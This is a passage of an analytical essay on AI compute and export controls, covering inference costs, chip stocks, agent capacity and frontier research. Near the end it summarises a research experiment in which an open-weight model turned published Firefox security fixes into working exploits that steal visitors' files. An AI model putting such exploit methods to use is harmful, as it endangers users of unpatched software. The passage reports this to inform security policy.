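Reinforcement learning makes training depend on inference. The model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Each attempt requires running the model, so a developer with little inference capacity will also train more slowly. Heim expected the distinction between training and deployment to become "increasingly fuzzy", and pointed to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system that learned partly by playing against itself.

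Figures for how leading labs divide their compute don't cleanly separate training from inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development, which includes training, and inference for its users. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. The research half must also include much inference, both for reinforcement learning and for the agents that OpenAI's staff use. Comparable figures for the other leading labs are lacking.

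### Can cheaper inference make a small stock go far?

The main objection to Heim's view is that the same result keeps getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Heim conceded that a given capability becomes easier to obtain over time, which makes it hard to build a security policy around particular capabilities.

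A hidden stock of old chips would not get the full benefit, because prices fall partly as suppliers install better chips and can also fall when suppliers accept lower profits. The owner of a fixed stock gains only from better models and software. If these cut the computing needed for a task fivefold in a year, the 12,000 H200s could run 84,000 agents as capable as today's 16,800. Their share of the world's agent capacity would fall by 78% if that capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same year.

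Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, Zhu estimated that the price of a given level of quality halved each year. The estimate is fragile, because leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination (test questions leaking into training data) changed the rate of decline by two-thirds of the headline figure. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

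The two studies disagree about how much prices have fallen, but Zhu's result for completed tasks does not contradict Roodman's. Roodman asked what last year's performance costs today, while Zhu's price per task reflects the models people choose, which use more test-time compute. Cheaper inference therefore helps someone who needs only a fixed level of ability much more than someone trying to keep up with the best models.

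Open weights help the same people by removing the cost of training. In at least one dangerous field, these people also do not have to wait long for good models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had matched the cyber ability that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier.

### Mass deployment

The argument for controlling production is strongest when the aim is to run as many capable agents as possible. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. Those chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or tens to hundreds of millions with today's most capable models. The 88,000 agents that China's pre-control A100s might support are a negligible fraction of either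 total.

Even the newer chips that China bought legally add little on this scale. If each of China's 1.5 million H20s ran as many agents as an H200, they would support 2.1 million agents, about as many as 37,000 GB300s would. That assumption is optimistic, because prefill needs arithmetic speed and the H20 has less of it than the H200.

Ordinary chat needs less compute. If OpenAI's even split still applied at the end of 2025, it was serving around a billion users with about 870,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, serving everyone in China would take about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, less than half the compute Chinese companies had at the time. A small share of the world's compute can therefore be enough to provide chatbots to a whole country, but far too little to provide a team of agents to every worker.

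The value of a lead in agents depends on whether there is useful work for them. Li and Bye warn that supply could outrun demand. Agents that nobody needs would give their owner no advantage, so a large controllable share would then matter less than it appears to from the raw numbers.

### Frontier research

Leading labs depend on recent chips even more than the world as a whole does. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The chips it had at the start would make up at most 6% of that total. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips already provided most of it. A lab cut off from new production would fall behind within a year or two, even if it kept all its old chips.

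Research also uses a growing amount of inference. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. That growth rate cannot last long, since it would mean a roughly 4,000-fold increase in a year, but it shows how quickly a research team can absorb inference capacity. Heim's point about AI employees was speculative when he made it, but it now describes a large and growing part of how OpenAI works.

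Controls hold back research less than you would expect from these numbers, because discoveries spread. Heim described new ideas as multipliers of compute, and thought someone could pick up valuable ones by talking to the right people at parties in San Francisco. Such leaks, like distillation, help Chinese developers make up for having less compute. But a lab still needs chips to test and apply what it learns, so Heim overstated the problem in believing that leaks "completely" undermined American export controls.

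### A single harmful use

Controlling new chip production offers almost no protection when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox browser. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches most users, and the model worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws they repaired. In an offline test, it compromised six recent versions without human help, for about $1,000 each. The web pages it created could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The same method failed against Chrome, though the researchers thought it might work with better prompting or a stronger model.

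At $3 an hour, $1,000 rents an H100 for about 330 hours, or a server with eight of them for less than two days. No plausible chip shortage would prevent an attacker from getting that much compute, and neither would licences, a registry or the retirement of every A100 in the world. The attacker could also pay a cloud company that hosts the model.

With more compute, defenders could run far more agents than an attacker to find and repair flaws. But this attack exploits the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, so stopping it requires software makers to shorten that delay.
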